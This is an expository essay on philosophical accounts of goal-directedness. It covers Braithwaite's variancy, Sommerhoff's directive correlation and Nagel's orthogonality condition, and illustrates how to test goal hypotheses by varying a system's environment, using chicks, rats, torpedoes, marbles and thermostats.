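# Modal accounts of goal-directedness, and testing for goals by varying a system's environment

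## What it means to pursue a goal, and why one observation cannot show it

Philosophers call behaviour goal-directed when it is aimed at an outcome rather than merely ending in it. Standard examples are a falcon hunting, a missile homing in on a ship and a kidney regulating the blood. Philosophers disagree about what this aiming is. Modal accounts define it by what the system would have done in different circumstances. From 1950 onwards, Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Christopher Boorse each developed a definition of this kind.

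Sommerhoff explained the idea by comparing a real chick with a lifelike dummy. Each brings its head down in exactly the same movement and hits a grain. Anyone who sees only one peck from each has no grounds for treating them differently. But if the grain had been two centimetres to the left, the chick would have pecked two centimetres to the left, while the dummy would have struck bare ground.

The sentence about the displaced grain is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in a situation that did not arise. A definition that relies on such statements is a modal definition ("modal" is the logician's word for matters of possibility and necessity). Evidence that a system meets a modal definition is hard to get. The peck happened once, with the grain in one place. Its counterfactual variants, the courses the same peck would have taken had the grain been elsewhere, never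 happened, so nobody can observe them. Filming the peck in slow motion would not help, since the dummy could match the chick frame by frame.

An observer can move the grain and wait for another peck. The second peck belongs to the same behavioural type as the first, meaning a kind of behaviour that can occur many times, but it is a separate occurrence. By watching twenty pecks at grains in twenty places, an observer can learn a good deal about how this chick pecks. Those pecks are evidence about the first one only if the first was typical. It might not have been, because a chick that normally follows the grain could once have jerked its head in a spasm and hit the grain by luck. The philosopher Israel Scheffler made a related objection to early theories of goals, as Tugby recounts in *The property of goal-directedness* (2024). He argued that if goals rest on observed behaviour, an observer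 can ascribe one only by looking at the conditions under which similar behaviour took place in the past. A goal hypothesis, the claim that a system's behaviour is directed at one stated outcome, is often about a single occurrence, but the evidence for it comes from other occurrences of the same type.

### Plasticity and persistence

Descriptions of goal-directed behaviour often include two properties, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) sets out as the philosopher Ernest Nagel understood them. Behaviour is plastic with respect to an outcome if the system reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if the system compensates for disturbances, within some range, so that it still reaches the outcome. A falcon shows plasticity if it heads for its prey from any corner of a field, and persistence if it changes course when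 the prey swerves.

Nagel's example was the water in the blood, which the human body holds at about 90 per cent. As Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When drinking or sweating moves the concentration well away from 90 per cent, both rates change in the direction and by roughly the amount needed to bring it back. The system is plastic because it can return to 90 per cent from above or below, and through either the kidneys or the muscles. It is persistent because it returns to 90 per cent despite disturbances such as drinking and sweating.

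Nagel also gave a more formal version. Call the system *S* and the state *G*, here a water content near 90 per cent. The parts of *S* that affect *G* are *A*, *B* and so on, and their conditions at a given moment are $A_x$, $B_y$ and so on. For example, *x* might be the rate at which the kidneys remove water, and *y* the rate at which the muscles release it. A primary variation is a change in one of these conditions that would take *S* out of *G* if the others stayed the same. *S* is "directively organized" towards *G* if, when a primary variation occurs, the parts change so that *S* is still in *G* at some later time, or on its way back. A further variable, $F_w$, covers the surroundings. A glass of water is a change in $F_w$ that would push the blood's water content above 90 per cent if *x* and *y* stayed the same, but *x* rises, *y* falls, and the level comes back. Nagel treated goal-directedness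 as a matter of degree. A system that can absorb a wider range of primary variations is more directively organised, and there is no threshold at which goal-directedness begins.

The word "would" matters in that definition because a disturbance counts as one only if it would have prevented the outcome had the system done nothing about it. A system can therefore have the capacity to compensate during an hour in which nothing disturbs it. Suppose a person's blood stays at 90 per cent water for that hour. A sealed jar of the same fluid also stays at 90 per cent, and a single reading from each is as uninformative as a single peck from the chick and the dummy. If someone added water to both, the person's body would bring the blood back to 90 per cent, while the fluid in the jar would stay diluted.

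Plasticity and persistence alone may not make a system goal-directed. As Bedau points out, a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side and after any nudge, but few people would say it has a goal. Nagel and Sommerhoff both added a condition to exclude such cases.

### Purpose without minds or backward causes

Talk of purpose had a poor reputation in the sciences when these ideas took shape. Critics complained that it makes later events cause earlier ones, as when a swallow is said to fly south because it will arrive somewhere warm. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) also lists the complaints that such talk attributes minds to mindless things and that it is untestable.

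In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to keep the concept of purpose without the backward cause. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which Pickering describes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* as a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The three men studied an object through its inputs (outside events that modify it) and its outputs (changes that it produces in its surroundings), leaving aside its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal was a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking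 mechanism qualifies as purposeful. A clock does not, because it moves towards no final condition, even though it is orderly and was designed for a purpose. A gun does not qualify either, since its owner can fire it at random.

In their analysis, negative feedback distinguishes the torpedo. Its steering responds to the margin of error between its present position and the target. The error and the signal that carries it both exist in the present, so no future event has to cause the steering.

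The phrase "may be interpreted" leaves open who does the interpreting, and Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition was vague. They also traced the concept of purpose to our awareness of our own voluntary acts, so the concept still originates in a mind, even though the description of the torpedo mentions none. Feedback during the movement also cannot be what separates all aimed behaviour from the rest. Their own counterexample is a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the strike on the way. A chick's peck may well be similar. The snake differs from a spring-loaded toy in where it would have struck if the frog had been sitting somewhere else when the strike began.

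*Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), an abridged chapter from a 1945 book by the Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell, lists marks of goal-directed activity that an observer can look for in animals and plants. Action stops when the organism reaches the goal and usually continues if it does not. The organism changes its method when one fails. The end-state varies less than the route to it, and conditions limit the activity without determining it. The single-celled animal *Stentor*, for example, changes its method when an experimenter directs a stream of irritating particles at it. It first bends away. If the stream continues, it reverses the beat of its cilia, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. The order is not fixed, and *Stentor* sometimes reverses its cilia before it tries bending.

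Some of Russell's cases are already the kind of experiment that a modal account calls for. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells until its count is back to normal. If an experimenter quickly replaces the lost blood by transfusion, the marrow does not start production. That result counts against the idea that the marrow responds to every bleeding with a fixed burst of new cells, and it fits the idea that the process is directed at a normal count. Similarly, a beetle struggling on its back stops when someone gives it an object to cling to.

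Russell drew a stronger conclusion than the engineers. He denied that either conscious purpose or mechanism explains such activity in general, and he treated an unconscious "striving" as a basic feature of life. His marks of goal-directedness do not depend on this view, because an observer can check whether *Stentor* changes its method without deciding whether it strives.

A record of observed behaviour is still not enough to define goal pursuit, because a system can pursue a goal that it never reaches. The 1943 paper describes a machine built to run into a moving light that overshoots it, overcorrects, and swings wider and wider until it misses altogether. If only actual arrivals count, this machine had no goal, which seems wrong. Tugby argues that the most obvious repair is to appeal to counterfactuals, so that the machine has the goal because of what it would do in other circumstances,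 such as if the light moved slowly enough for it to keep up. This repair makes the behavioural approach a modal one. But in Tugby's view the most obvious counterfactual formulations either meet counterexamples or become vacuous, so the details of the definition matter a great deal.

### Goals, functions and evidence

In everyday speech, a thing's goal and its function are nearly the same, but many things have a function and no goal. Okasha, in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, since goals belong to activities and processes, and to the organisms that carry them out. Tugby's examples are coat pegs and fridge magnets. People use them in pursuing goals, but a peg does not adjust its behaviour to anything.

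Even where a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright described freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. He wrote that experiments with artificial lights can establish that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. He thought the function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha corrects the biology (the benefit is more likely something such as avoiding predators) but agrees that a function can be something that merely accompanies the goal. Moving the lamp therefore shows what the plankton track, but finding out how the tracking benefits them requires studying survival or the history of selection. The separation also helps the tester because, as Tugby notes, one can often work out a system's goal while knowing little about its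 internal mechanisms or what each part is for.

A second distinction is between what makes a system goal-directed and how anyone can tell that it is. People could recognise gold by its colour and weight long before they knew what made it gold. Okasha accuses Nagel of confusing the two questions in a dispute with the biologist Ernst Mayr. Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it, chiefly a set of instructions in the genes. Nagel's main objection was that people reliably judge which processes have goals without observing any program. He reasoned that the judgment must rest on something else, and looked for a definition in terms of behaviour. Okasha replies that this does not refute Mayr, because goal-directedness may consist in being controlled by a program even if we detect it by watching behaviour.

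Patrick Suppes, in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, agreed with Nagel that we attribute goal-directedness to behaviour without any possibility of examining a program that controls it. That is surely right, but it is a claim about how we attribute goal-directedness, and Okasha can accept all of it.

This disagreement affects how much a test can prove. If Mayr is right, or if pursuing a goal requires an internal representation of it, then adjusting to changed circumstances is a symptom of pursuing a goal, and other things might produce the same symptom. If a modal account is right, adjusting is much more closely linked to pursuing a goal, because the trials sample the pattern that makes the hypothesis true. They are still only a sample, since the experimenter tries only some positions of the grain and tests pecks other than the one in question.

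### The steps of a test

Tugby describes the basic procedure as placing a system in different situations and seeing whether it changes its behaviour to reach the supposed goal. Doing this carefully takes several steps, which the example of the chick can illustrate.

The tester first states what the hypothesis predicts. "The chick is pecking at the grain" must be restated as something like "for any position of the grain within reach, the beak would land on it". The altered circumstances over which the behaviour should adjust are the hypothesis's range of variation. Unless the tester states this range, no result could count against the hypothesis.

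The next step is to choose rival explanations and conditions that distinguish between them. Perhaps the chick pecks at any small pale object, or always at the same spot in front of its feet. Moving the grain tests the second explanation but not the first, which can be tested by placing a pale bead beside the grain.

No one can observe how a single peck would have gone under other conditions, so the tester then runs trials with many pecks, by this chick or by others like it. The tester counts the hits in each condition and asks whether the goal hypothesis predicts the pattern better than its rivals. One rival, that the chick makes a fixed movement as a dummy would, predicts hits in one position and misses everywhere else.

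The tester then looks for errors in both directions. A chick that has just eaten may ignore the grain wherever it lies, and so fail a test for a goal it pursues when hungry. A dummy on a turntable will pass if the experimenter keeps turning it to face the grain. After checking for such errors, the tester interprets the result by asking whether it supports a claim about one peck or about the chick's pecking in general, what range of positions the claim covers, and whether the result reveals anything about what goes on inside the chick.

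## Braithwaite's definition: the range of conditions in which the goal is reached

Richard Braithwaite, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, asked how people can explain a present event by referring to a future one. He discussed this question in his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, *Teleological Explanation* (1947), and again in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), which grew out of his 1946 Tarner lectures.

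Braithwaite did not find conscious action difficult to explain. In *The First Decade (1948-57)*, Salmon gives the example of going to a shop for fresh pasta. The desire for pasta comes before the trip and explains it, even if the shop has sold out. The difficult cases for Braithwaite were those without conscious intention, such as rats in mazes and homing torpedoes. He aimed to show that a statement such as "the rat turned left in order to reach the food" conveys ordinary causal information.

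### From causal chains to the variancy

Larry Wright, in *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*, reconstructs Braithwaite's analysis as a two-step translation. Braithwaite began from the idea that goal-directed behaviour shows "persistence towards the goal under varying conditions". The first step restates this idea as the claim that, from a given initial state, the system will achieve the goal in a variety of surroundings. The second, harder step removes the words "achieve" and "goal" from that claim.

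Braithwaite's definition concerns a system *b* in an initial state *e*, such as a hungry rat at the entrance to a maze. The field conditions, *f*, are all the factors outside the rat that causally affect the behaviour in question, such as which passages are open and how bright the light is. Braithwaite assumed that *b*, *e* and *f* together determine everything the rat does over a given period. He called the resulting series of events the causal chain, *c*. For a given rat in a given state, each set of field conditions therefore produces exactly one chain, which we can write as $c(f)$.

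Let Γ be a type of event, such as the rat biting into the food. A chain has what Braithwaite called the Γ-goal-attaining property if it ends in an event of type Γ and contains no other event of that type. Despite its name, the property involves no aims. In the rat example, anyone who can recognise a bite can check whether a chain has it.

The variancy is the class of all sets of field conditions whose chains have this property, given *b* and *e*. With *V* for the variancy,

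$$V = \{\, f : c(f) \text{ ends in an event of type } \Gamma \text{ and contains no other} \,\}$$

The behaviour is plastic with respect to Γ if *V* has more than one member.

This is a narrower notion of plasticity than the general one, which covers different starting points as well as different routes. Braithwaite held the state of the system fixed and varied its surroundings. Tugby cites the philosopher Justin Garson's remark that when theorists like Braithwaite speak of different initial positions, they mean entirely different environmental conditions, not just different places in one environment. Salmon presents plasticity (having several ways to the goal) and variancy (reaching it in many conditions) as separate features of behaviour, but in Braithwaite's definition plasticity depends on variancy. Since *f* includes only factors that affect the behaviour, a change in *f* normally changes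 the chain too, so a variancy with several members usually means several routes.

Braithwaite's analysis also avoids a difficulty in the feedback account that Rosenblueth and colleagues had given ten years earlier. Israel Scheffler objected that feedback from a goal requires an object to send the signals, and that often no such object exists. For example, a passenger standing in a lurching train thrusts out a foot to stay upright, but nothing at the spot where the foot will land guides it there. Braithwaite could treat the lurches as field conditions and the variancy as the class of lurches after which the passenger is still standing. This definition doesn't require a signal from the goal.

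Braithwaite also meant the analysis to cover systems that keep something steady, as the body does with the amount of water in its blood. Wright suggests that Braithwaite would have let Γ concern a quantity that stays within certain limits under several sets of field conditions. A steady level has no obvious final event, but one could choose "completes an hour without leaving the range" as Γ, since that happens once, at the end of the hour.

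### What a prediction needs

Suppose three passages, A, B and C, lead from the maze entrance to the food, and A is the shortest. The table lists six field conditions for one hungry rat. The light is on and the passages are open unless otherwise noted.

| Field conditions | What the rat does | Reaches the food? |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: everything open | Runs through A | Yes |
| $f_2$: A shut | Tries A, turns back, takes B | Yes |
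| $f_3$: A and B shut | Tries both, then takes C | Yes |
| $f_4$: light off | Feels its way along the wall of A | Yes |
| $f_5$: A, B and C shut | Runs back and forth | No |
| $f_6$: smell of a cat | Freezes at the entrance | No |

Of these six, $f_1$, $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ belong to the variancy, so the rat's behaviour is plastic with respect to reaching the food.

Suppose an observer knows that tomorrow the experimenter will either leave everything open or shut A, with the light on and no cat present. Both possibilities belong to the variancy, so the observer can predict that the rat will reach the food without knowing whether it will go through A or B. In general, if *L* is the class of conditions that might occur, the prediction is safe when every member of *L* is also in *V*.

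To make this kind of prediction, an observer must know about the rat (which conditions belong to *V*) and about its surroundings (which conditions belong to *L*). The observer may lack either. If the light might also fail tomorrow, *L* must include a seventh condition, darkness with A shut, which the table does not cover. The observer cannot make the prediction until someone finds out whether the rat would reach its goal in that condition.

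When some of the conditions that might occur lie outside the variancy, the observer can give only a probability that the goal will be reached. Suppose that $f_1$ has a probability of 50 per cent, $f_2$ 20 per cent, $f_3$ and $f_4$ 10 per cent each, and $f_5$ and $f_6$ 5 per cent each. The rat then has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the food. In another laboratory, where all three passages are shut half the time and the cat's smell gets in 5 per cent of the time, the same rat has a 45 per cent chance. The variancy is the same in both laboratories. It contains four of the six conditions, but that implies a two in three chance only if all six are equally likely.

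Strictly, each row of the table covers many sets of field conditions, because *f* includes every relevant factor, such as draughts and noises. A "yes" is correct only if the rat succeeds in all of them. Braithwaite assumes that *b*, *e* and *f* fix the chain, which implies that if the rat reaches the food on Monday with A shut but fails on Tuesday with A shut, something must have differed between the two days. Perhaps the rat was less hungry on Tuesday, which is a difference in *e*, or a door slammed, which is a difference in *f*. If behaviour is partly random, a set of field conditions does not determine whether the goal is reached, and the definition would have to refer to probabilities.

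### Learning the variancy by deduction or by induction

Braithwaite distinguished two ways of finding out which conditions belong to a variancy. One is to deduce them from causal laws. An engineer who knows how a homing torpedo steers can calculate its course against each evasive manoeuvre by the target and see which courses end in a hit. The other is induction from past cases. People have watched many rats in many mazes and can generalise from what they saw, even though nobody can calculate a rat's path from the physics and chemistry of its body.

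Braithwaite thought that a teleological explanation adds something only when our knowledge of the range of conditions comes from induction. The engineer can already predict both the torpedo's route and the hit from causal laws. As Salmon puts Braithwaite's view, explaining the torpedo's movements by its goal is then merely shorthand for a more complicated causal explanation, and not very interesting philosophically. No such causal explanation is available for the rat, so "It turned left in order to reach the food" draws on knowledge that the speaker has in no other form. That knowledge supports predictions about new cases, such as that the rat will take C when A and B are shut, even if nobody has yet seen it do so. Any test of a goal hypothesis also faces the problem of how far past runs can stand in for the run in question.

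On this view, the value of a teleological explanation depends on what people happen to know. Salmon notes that Braithwaite's account gives no reason to think a purely physical and chemical explanation of the rat's behaviour impossible. If physiologists one day derived the rat's path from the workings of its nerve cells, the explanation in terms of food would become shorthand too, although the rat and its variancy would not have changed. People can also have both kinds of knowledge about a single system. For example, engineers who have calculated a torpedo's course in calm water may still need sea trials to learn what it does in a storm.

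### Where the definition includes too much

A variancy with two members is enough for plasticity, and Wright points out that a lifeless object can easily meet that standard. A lump of clay dropped from a given height hits a certain spot on the floor in still air, and it hits the same spot if one draught pushes it to the left and another pushes it back by the same amount. The clay's variancy therefore has at least two members, though nobody thinks the clay is aiming at the floor.

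Braithwaite could reply that plasticity comes in degrees, a view Tugby attributes to both him and Nagel. The clay would then be plastic to a very small degree, because almost any other combination of draughts would carry it away from the spot. But this reply does not help with heavier objects. A boulder that falls off a cliff lands within a metre of the same place in almost any wind. If Γ is landing in that area, the boulder's variancy is enormous, and may be larger than that of a gull that lands on a ledge in the same winds. The size of the variancy does not distinguish the gull, which reaches the ledge by responding to the wind, from the boulder, which hardly responds at all.

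Some of Wright's other objections concern the definition's wording. A goal need not be the end of the chain, since eating lunch may be a person's goal even though it is only one episode in a trip to the zoo. Braithwaite spoke of events over a period of time, so a tester can deal with this by choosing a period that ends with lunch. Choosing Γ is harder. An animal looking for a shady place to rest may cross several patches of shade on the way. If Γ is "being in shade", the chain contains more than one such event and fails the definition. Wright thought that "restful" and any other description would run into the same trouble. A narrower Γ, such as "lying down in shade and staying there for ten minutes", avoids the problem in this case. But the example shows that a goal hypothesis can fail because of how the tester words the outcome, even when the animal does just what the tester had in mind.

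### Does the variancy include conditions that never occur?

Philosophers disagree about whether Braithwaite's definition is modal. Wright reads it as "a subjunctive statement of goal-attainment" that covers various possible conditions. Scheffler seems to have read it the same way, because he attacked it with hypothetical field conditions. He imagined what a cat at an empty mousehole would do if a mouse or a bowl of cream were there.

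The philosopher Lowell Nissen read Braithwaite's definition differently. Tugby reports that Nissen called theories of this kind "trial and success" theories, because they tie having a goal to being observed to reach it, and objected that they leave out behaviour directed at goals a system never reaches. Tugby accepts that the label fits Braithwaite's theory. In 1976, Andrew Woodfield sketched a counterfactual version that used Braithwaite's vocabulary and added a condition about obstacles.

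The two readings give different results for systems that fail, like the machine that overshot its moving light. Suppose someone fires a torpedo of a new design once, in a storm, and it misses. Its variancy is empty if it includes only conditions in which the torpedo actually hit, but not if it also includes conditions, such as a calm sea, in which the torpedo would have hit.

For a single piece of behaviour, only the modal reading makes sense. When a rat runs the maze on Tuesday, it does so under one set of field conditions. If the variancy of that run contained only conditions that occurred, it could never have more than one member, and no run would be plastic. A defender of Nissen's reading has to treat *b* and *e* as kinds that recur (hungry rats at the entrance to a maze) and count the conditions in which members of the kind have succeeded. The definition then applies to a type of behaviour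 and does not address what this rat was doing on Tuesday.

Braithwaite's deductive route also favours the modal reading. An engineer can deduce that a torpedo would hit its target in a calm sea before anyone has fired one, which would be impossible if the variancy were a record of past hits. Even the inductive route is of little use for prediction unless it supports conclusions about conditions outside the record. People learn a rat's variancy by "trial and success", but the variancy has to include more conditions than they have observed.

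Braithwaite's view of laws complicates this conclusion. What would have happened in a calm sea depends on the laws of nature, and he agreed with David Hume that nature contains no necessary connections. In a passage that Salmon quotes, he wrote that laws are "objectively just universals of fact", and he attributed the difference between a law and an accidental generalisation to their different roles in our thinking. In Salmon's example, every apple in a certain refrigerator may be yellow, but this gives no reason to think that a red apple would turn yellow if someone put it there. A law does support conclusions about cases that never arise. Salmon regards it as an unsolved problem whether anything objective accounts for this difference. Braithwaite's definition is modal in form, since it refers to conditions that may never occur, but he did not think that "would" described anything in nature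 beyond what actually happens.

The claim about a calm sea rests on regularities about rudders, motors and water in general, and these can hold even if no torpedo of this design ever hits anything. Braithwaite's account is therefore still not a trial-and-success theory.

The modal reading answers Nissen's complaint when a system fails because of its surroundings, but not when the system's own state makes success impossible. Wright's example is a fish struggling in a net from which, given its initial state and the laws of nature, it cannot escape. Its variancy is empty, yet it seems to be trying to get free. One could reply that the net is outside the fish and so belongs to the field conditions, which include possible nets with a hole large enough to swim through. A bird trying to take off with a broken wing is a harder case, because the damage is in the bird and no change in the wind or the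 ground would get it into the air. To count the bird as trying to fly, Braithwaite would have had to let the bird's initial state *e* vary along with the field conditions *f*, and to specify which changes in *e* leave its goal the same.

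## Sommerhoff's definition: responses matched to circumstances

Unlike Braithwaite's definition, Gerd Sommerhoff's distinguishes the gull that lands on a ledge from the boulder that falls onto one. In a stronger wind, the gull would have had to beat its wings harder to reach the ledge, and it would have done so. The boulder would still have hit the ledge without adjusting to the wind.

Sommerhoff called this kind of match directive correlation. He defined it in *Analytical Biology* (1950) and restated it in a 1969 paper and two books, *Logic of the Living Brain* (1974) and *Life, Brain and Consciousness* (1990). The chick and the dummy appear in the 1974 book. In *A Sharper Image* (2020), the statistician Stern describes directive correlation as an objective property that an observer can find in a system's behaviour without assuming any hidden mental state. As Tugby notes, Sommerhoff defined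 it in counterfactual terms, so it covers conditions that never occur.

### Four variables and three moments

Suppose a chick pecks at a grain rolling slowly down a tilted board. The chick sees the grain at time $t_0$. Sommerhoff calls the grain's position and speed at that moment the coenetic variable, from the Greek for "common", because both the chick's response and the grain's later position depend on it. The beak comes down at $t_1$. The direction in which the chick has turned its head is the response, and the place the grain has reached is the environmental variable. Because these two match, the grain is in the beak at $t_2$. This outcome is the focal condition.

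If the grain is 10° to the right when the chick sees it, and rolls another 5° before the beak lands, the chick has to turn 15° to hit it. If the chick turned only 10°, to where the grain was, it would miss. When the grain lies still, the coenetic and environmental variables have the same value, which makes them easy to confuse.

The head and the grain end up in line because both depend on the state of things at $t_0$, so nothing at $t_2$ has to act backwards in time. The chick doesn't need feedback during the movement, and a snake that strikes too fast to correct its aim also fits the definition. The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, restated Sommerhoff's scheme as a theory of regulation and treated feedback as one way among others of producing the match. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the body generate more heat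 when the blood cools. This is feedback, because the blood has to cool first. But if someone drives ice-cold air past the cow, a thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

The definition can be put more formally. Let $c$ be a value of the coenetic variable, $r(c)$ the response that would follow from it, and $e(c)$ the environmental value that would follow from it. Let $K$ be the range of variation and $G$ the focal condition. The core of directive correlation is then

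$$\text{for every } c \text{ in } K,\quad r(c) \text{ and } e(c) \text{ together would bring about } G$$

In 1950 Sommerhoff added two requirements. The first is that the response and the environmental variable both change when $c$ changes. The second is that a response suited to one value of $c$ would not bring about $G$ in the circumstances that go with another. These requirements exclude the boulder, because it has no response that could be wrong for the wind.

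Conant and Ashby kept only the core of Sommerhoff's definition. In their example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, the coenetic variable includes the angle of the bird's flight, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light. The hunter's brain is a good regulator if the shot hits the bird for every value of these. A gun whose shot spread widely enough to hit the bird wherever the hunter pointed it would satisfy this condition but not Sommerhoff's.

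In the 1969 version, which Stern quotes, Sommerhoff loosened the link between match and outcome by requiring only that the match be a necessary condition for $G$. He wrote the match as an equation, $f(a,e) = 0$, where $a$ describes the action and $e$ the environment. The change matters when an action matches the environment but still fails. For example, a chick can land its beak exactly on a grain that someone has glued to the floor and get nothing to eat. Under the 1950 wording, this peck was not directively correlated with respect to eating, because the matched pair did not bring eating about, but under the 1969 wording it could still have been directed at eating.

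### The chick and the dummy in numbers

The grain now lies still, at an angle between 30° to the left of the chick's beak (−30°) and 30° to the right (+30°). The focal condition is that the beak comes down within 2° of the grain. The dummy's head always points to 0°. The table gives invented but realistic figures for what the chick and the dummy would do.

| Grain | Chick's head | Chick's error | Dummy's head | Dummy's error |
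|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | −29° | 1° | 0° | 30° |
| −20° | −20° | 0° | 0° | 20° |
| −10° | −11° | 1° | 0° | 10° |
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| +10° | +10° | 0° | 0° | 10° |
| +20° | +21° | 1° | 0° | 20° |
| +30° | +28° | 2° | 0° | 30° |

If the grain was in fact at 0°, only the middle row happened, and in that row the chick and the dummy do the same thing. The other six rows are counterfactual. The chick's peck is directively correlated with the grain's position if the chick would have stayed within 2° in all six, and at the angles in between.

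The dummy would also hit a grain at 1° or at −2°, so its variancy has many members. That is enough for plasticity in Braithwaite's sense but not for directive correlation, because the dummy's head would point the same way each time. A fixed head can cover only 4° of grain positions, so any system that hits grains across the whole 60° must be able to point its head in at least 15 directions.

Sommerhoff also stressed how unlikely such matches are to arise by accident. In the 1990 book he traced our sense of wonder at living things to this improbability. For the chick it is easy to calculate. Suppose the grain's angle and the head's angle were independent of each other, with every value between −30° and +30° equally likely for both. The probability of an error of 2° or less would be

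$$1 - \left(\frac{58}{60}\right)^2 \approx 0.066$$

or about one peck in fifteen. Stern points out that if the equation demands an exact match between continuous quantities, the probability of meeting it by chance is zero. The 2° tolerance is what lifts it to one in fifteen here.

### Degrees, and how long the match takes to arise

Directive correlation is greater when it holds over a wider range of variation. A chick whose stiff neck let it turn its head only 10° either way would still hit grains between −12° and +12°, but its pecking would be directively correlated over 24° instead of 60°.

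This works well for comparing two chicks on one variable, but less well when several variables matter. One chick might hit grains across 60° but only at a distance of 3 cm, while another might hit them across 30° at any distance from 1 to 5 cm. Neither range contains the other, so the definition does not rank them. It also gives no common unit for comparing a chick with a homing missile. It is therefore best to state a degree of directive correlation as the range itself.

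Sommerhoff applied the same scheme to short-term adjustment, learning and evolution, which differ in the time between the coenetic variable and the response. When a chick turns its head towards a grain, the gap is a fraction of a second. For learning, it may be weeks. Suppose a chick grows up in a yard where the yellow specks are grain and the white ones are grit, and learns to peck only at yellow. If the colours had been reversed during those weeks, it would have learned to peck at white. The coenetic variable is the make-up of the yard during the chick's early life, and the response is its current preference.

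In evolution the gap covers many generations. Mice on pale sand may have pale coats because owls caught the darker ones. If the sand had been dark all that time, the mice would probably be dark too. But if someone covers the sand with soot tonight, the mice will still be pale tomorrow. Their colour is matched to the ground only on the long time scale. An experimenter who moves a grain or darkens some sand and then watches for an hour is therefore testing for short-term adjustment. If the system doesn't adjust, learning or evolution may still have produced a match.

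The evolutionary case also raises a doubt about whether directive correlation is enough for having a goal. Okasha writes that accepting Darwinism means rejecting the idea that evolution is in any sense goal-directed, even though the organisms it produces behave in goal-directed ways. If directive correlation were enough, the lineage of mice would seem to have been pursuing camouflage. Someone who accepts Okasha's view has to say either that goals require the short-term kind of match, or that directive correlation is necessary for having a goal but not sufficient.

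### Why the two variables must be independent

Many lifeless things reach the same end state from many starting points. One example is a 5-gram marble in a round bowl whose curve has a radius of 10 cm. When the marble is 1 cm to the left of the lowest point, gravity pulls it back along the slope with a force of about 5 millinewtons. At 2 cm the force is about 10 millinewtons, and on the right-hand side it acts in the opposite direction. A table of positions and forces would look much like the chick's, with every force suited to bringing the marble back. The coenetic variable would be the point of release, and the focal condition would be rest at the bottom. A swinging pendulum gives a similar table, since gravity pulls the bob back harder the further it is from its lowest point.

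The orthogonality requirement excludes such tables. The response and the circumstances must be able to vary independently, so that simple physical law does not force them to match. In the 1969 wording, random combinations of $a$ and $e$ must be conceivable as initial states of the system, and its mechanism must then bring about the match. The chick meets this requirement because its head can easily be at −15° when a grain is at +20°. The marble fails because no marble in that bowl can be 1 cm from the bottom and subject to a pull of 10 millinewtons, or to a pull away from the centre. The marble's match also lacks the improbability that impressed Sommerhoff, since a mismatch is impossible.

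The marble still fails Sommerhoff's definition if we choose other variables, such as its position and speed. These can vary independently, because someone can flick the marble from any point at any speed. But the definition also requires that mismatched pairs of values not bring about the outcome, and every combination of position and speed brings the marble to rest at the bottom, unless it is going fast enough to leave the bowl.

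### Nagel's version, and whether a thermostat passes

Ernest Nagel adopted orthogonality from Sommerhoff but worded it differently. He required that, within certain limits, the value of one variable at a given moment be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. Okasha calls the requirement "somewhat obscure", and Bedau shows how much depends on which variables Nagel meant.

If the definition accepts any two independent variables, it excludes a plain pendulum but admits one that hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature, and one that hangs from a drifting balloon, where gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. If it instead requires two independent forces that restore the end state, it admits the kidneys and muscles that regulate the water in the blood, but also a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it. Requiring the two forces to be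 coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but in Bedau's view it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds to the blood and neither responds to the other.

Sommerhoff's version avoids these difficulties for all three pendulums. The bob comes to rest at its lowest point whatever the length of the rubber band, the height of the balloon or the strength of the magnet. Neither variable has to suit the other, so there is no match for a mechanism to produce.

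On another reading of Nagel, the force that disturbs the system must be independent of the force that restores it. This excludes the marble and every pendulum, but it also excludes a thermostat. Suppose a room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. To stay at 20 °C, it needs 1,000 watts of heating when it is 10 °C outside and 2,000 watts when it is 0 °C. A working thermostat matches the heating to the heat loss, so the two are not independent.

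Woodfield pressed this kind of objection, and Nagel replied that one should set aside any dependence that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If someone unhitches the governor from the engine, any speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because only the linkage, and no law of nature, ties the two together. Bedau answers that the same is true of the marble, since if someone shatters the bowl, the marble's displacement no longer produces a force that returns it to where it was. The bowl's shape ties displacement to force just as the linkage ties speed to spread, so on this reading the marble counts as goal-directed again.

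Sommerhoff's remark about initial states suggests a test that doesn't require taking the system apart. If an intact thermostat is switched on in a room at 20 °C with frost outside, the room at first loses 2,000 watts while the heater supplies nothing. The room then cools slightly, and the thermostat brings the heater's output up to match the loss. The output has to suit the weather, because 2,000 watts on a 10 °C day would eventually heat the room to 30 °C. An intact bowl never allows such a mismatch, because the marble's position immediately determines the pull on it. Sommerhoff's version therefore excludes the settling marble and keeps the thermostat. Nagel's condition does the same if any two independent variables are enough, but it then also admits the pendulums on the rubber band and the balloon, which Sommerhoff's version excludes.

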